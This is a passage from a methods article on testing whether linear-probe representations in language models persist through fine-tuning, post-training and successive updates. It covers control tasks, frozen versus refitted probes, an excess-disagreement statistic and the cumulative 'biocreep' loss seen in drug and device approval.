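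| Control | Expected result | If it turns out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Control runs with added noise | A loss clearly above the margin | There may be a ceiling, a software error or too few runs. |
| Untrained model with random weights | AUC close to the text-only baseline | The probe may not need anything the model learned. |
| Text-only classifier | AUC well below the probe's | The text may be enough to predict the property. |
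| Random labels attached to words | AUC well below the score on the real labels | The probe may be flexible enough to learn arbitrary rules. |

The last of these is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 and Belinkov describes. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones.

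Shuffling the labels of individual examples instead tests whether information leaked from the training texts to the test texts. When Laubrock did this, the probes' mean AUC on held-out texts was 0.50, which is good evidence against leakage. The check doesn't measure the probe's flexibility, because even a very flexible probe cannot predict labels that follow no rule.

A few studies already use such controls. Ternovtsii and Bilak included a standard routing method as a negative control, and it fell outside their equivalence band. Habbati and colleagues compared their unlearned models with both the retrained models and an untrained network.

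### When decodability stays the same but the representation changes

Even a sensitive test of decodability can pass when the representation has changed, because a refitted probe adapts to the change. For example, in Laubrock's *Represented but misread*, models judged whether statements were true. Some statements were simple ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and others were negated ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"). The table shows results for Apertus on the negated statements, with Laubrock's d′ values converted to AUC.

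| Source of the judgement | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Each probe was trained separately for each version of the model. In the base model, the direction that separated true from false simple statements put negated statements in the wrong order. Laubrock suggests that this direction encoded whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". After fine-tuning, the corresponding direction also worked for negated statements. The first row shows no change, so an equivalence test on it would have missed both the change for negated statements and the repair of the model's answers.

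In the main experiment, Laubrock used six base models and their post-trained versions to study the classification of German texts as human or AI-written. Laubrock trained probes on one version, applied them to the other, and recorded how much d′ fell compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version. At the text positions, the average loss across models was at most 0.15 at every depth. On the short chats, where the test was informative, no model lost more than 0.16. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss grew to between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers.

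Laubrock rescaled each version's activations using that version's own statistics, so the probes were not quite frozen. The results show that the direction separating the classes changed little at the text positions, but a company that kept the old scaling constants might see a larger loss.

Probes refitted at the last position still worked, but in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. The models' own answers also became less accurate, and their d′ fell by an average of 0.34. To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of two models. Apertus's answers on the textbook summaries had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after. Copying the base model's states at the question positions into the middle of the fine-tuned model restored d′ to 0.41, whereas copying the states at the text positions gave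 a d′ of −0.11.

In the lower layers of Apertus, however, copying the text states alone transferred part of the change, so the representation of the text had changed there in a way that affected the answers. The probes had detected little of this, but they were mostly at their ceiling on these summaries.

### When behaviour changes before the representation

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting*, Luo and colleagues compared how quickly fine-tuning changed models' outputs and their internal representations. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to nearly zero.

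At each checkpoint, Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify symbols, using only sequences with the three remaining expansions. They tested the probes on sequences in which a symbol used a deleted expansion. Accuracy stayed close to 1 after the models stopped generating these expansions, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training. The models could also still use deleted expansions in the context to predict what came next, and this ability declined at about the same time as the representation.

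A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone gave similar results. It largely stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its representations of coherent French sentences only later became more like those of the same sentences with their words scrambled.

This design includes a check on assay sensitivity, because the probes eventually detected a loss. Their high early scores were therefore not due to an inability to detect one. But Luo and colleagues report the highest accuracy across layers, which would not show a loss confined to some layers.

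Their results also show why a persistence claim should state the length of training. The time until the models stopped generating deleted expansions was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Tripling the learning rate would make the first change happen about three times as fast and the second about nine times as fast. A control arm therefore needs the same learning rate and number of steps as the treated arm.

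The two studies support different claims about persistence.

| Meaning of persistence | Laubrock, authorship, after post-training | Luo and colleagues, before the slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Little change at the text positions, some losses where the answer forms | Persisted |
| Frozen probe | Approximate support at the text positions, clear losses where the answer forms | No evidence, because each checkpoint had its own probe |
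| Geometry | Similar separating direction at the text positions only | Deleted and remaining expansions of a symbol still had similar representations |
| Use | Changed | Persisted for interpreting context but not for generating text |

### Equal averages, different cases

An average can also stay the same while individual results change. Singh gathered public records of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of these the models still got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

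Singh studied models' answers rather than probes, but the same cancellation can occur when a probe starts to misclassify some cases and correctly classifies others it used to get wrong. This matters if the newly misclassified cases have something in common, such as a particular kind of harmful request.

For one fixed pair of models, a researcher can count the lost cases directly. The researcher has to choose the probe's threshold in advance and count a case as decoded if its score falls on the correct side. If the original model's probe decodes 2,000 independent cases and the changed model's probe misses 60 of them, the loss is 3%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3.7%, which the researcher can compare with a margin for lost cases.

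A claim about a training procedure needs one more step, because two control runs will also disagree on some cases. The quantity to test is how much more the arms disagree with each other than runs within the same arm do:

excess disagreement = disagreement between arms − average disagreement within arms

Suppose that control runs decode a particular case with probability p and treated runs with probability q. If the runs are independent, a control run and a treated run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two control runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two treated runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

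(p − q)²

The expected excess is the average of this quantity over all cases, so it is zero only if every case is equally likely to be decoded in both arms. Two invented examples show why raw disagreement is not enough.

| Pattern | Change in share decoded | Disagreement between arms | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in both arms decode every case 70% of the time | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| For 10% of cases, the chance of decoding falls from 90% to 10%. For another 10%, it rises from 10% to 90%. The rest are always decoded. | 0 | 0.164 | 0.128 |

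The arms disagree far more often in the first example, but only because individual runs are unpredictable. In the second example, training has changed which cases the probe can decode.

To test this, the group could divide its 24 runs at random into six blocks, each with two control runs and two treated runs, and calculate the excess in each block. The six results are independent, so an ordinary one-sided t-test applies. With an invented mean excess of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.012 across blocks, the upper limit is

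0.015 + 2.015 × 0.012/√6 = 0.025

A margin of 0.05 would allow one case in 20 to switch from always decoded to never decoded, or the reverse, and this result would pass. The group did not register such a test, so it should call the result exploratory.

### Small losses over successive versions

Most models go through several updates, and a company may test each new version only against the one before. If each update is allowed to lower AUC by up to 0.02, five updates can lower it by up to 0.10. Losses can add up this way even when every test result is correct. If each update lowers AUC by 0.01, then with enough runs all five tests will almost certainly pass, and the total loss will be 0.05.

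A margin defined as a share of the advantage has the same problem if the group recalculates the margin for every version. Five updates that each preserve 80% of the advantage leave 0.8⁵, or 33%, of it. At horizon 4, the advantage would fall from 0.18 to 0.06.

Drug researchers call this biocreep. Drug B may be slightly worse than drug A but pass as non-inferior, then serve as the standard for drug C, and so on. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using the same high-quality comparator throughout. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. For a probe, this means comparing each version of the model with the original and keeping the margin calculated from the original advantage.

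*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity. Each update worsened one measure by half the margin and improved the other by a quarter of it. The measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next, so every two updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version ended up with software clearly worse than the original on both measures.

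Comparing only with the original can also miss a loss, because version 4 can lose everything version 3 gained over the original and still pass. In another simulation, where updates first improved the software and then alternately harmed and improved it, this policy did little better than approving everything. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend policies that require a new version to pass against every previously approved one. Comparison with the original is enough for a claim that the original representation persists, but a company that wants to protect later improvements also needs the other comparisons.

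A representation's survival through earlier updates is also weak evidence that it will survive the next one. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the representation stayed almost intact for a long time and then decayed, even though the type of training had not changed. Testing a claim about a sequence of five updates requires runs that each repeat the whole sequence, and control runs that get the same total amount of neutral training.
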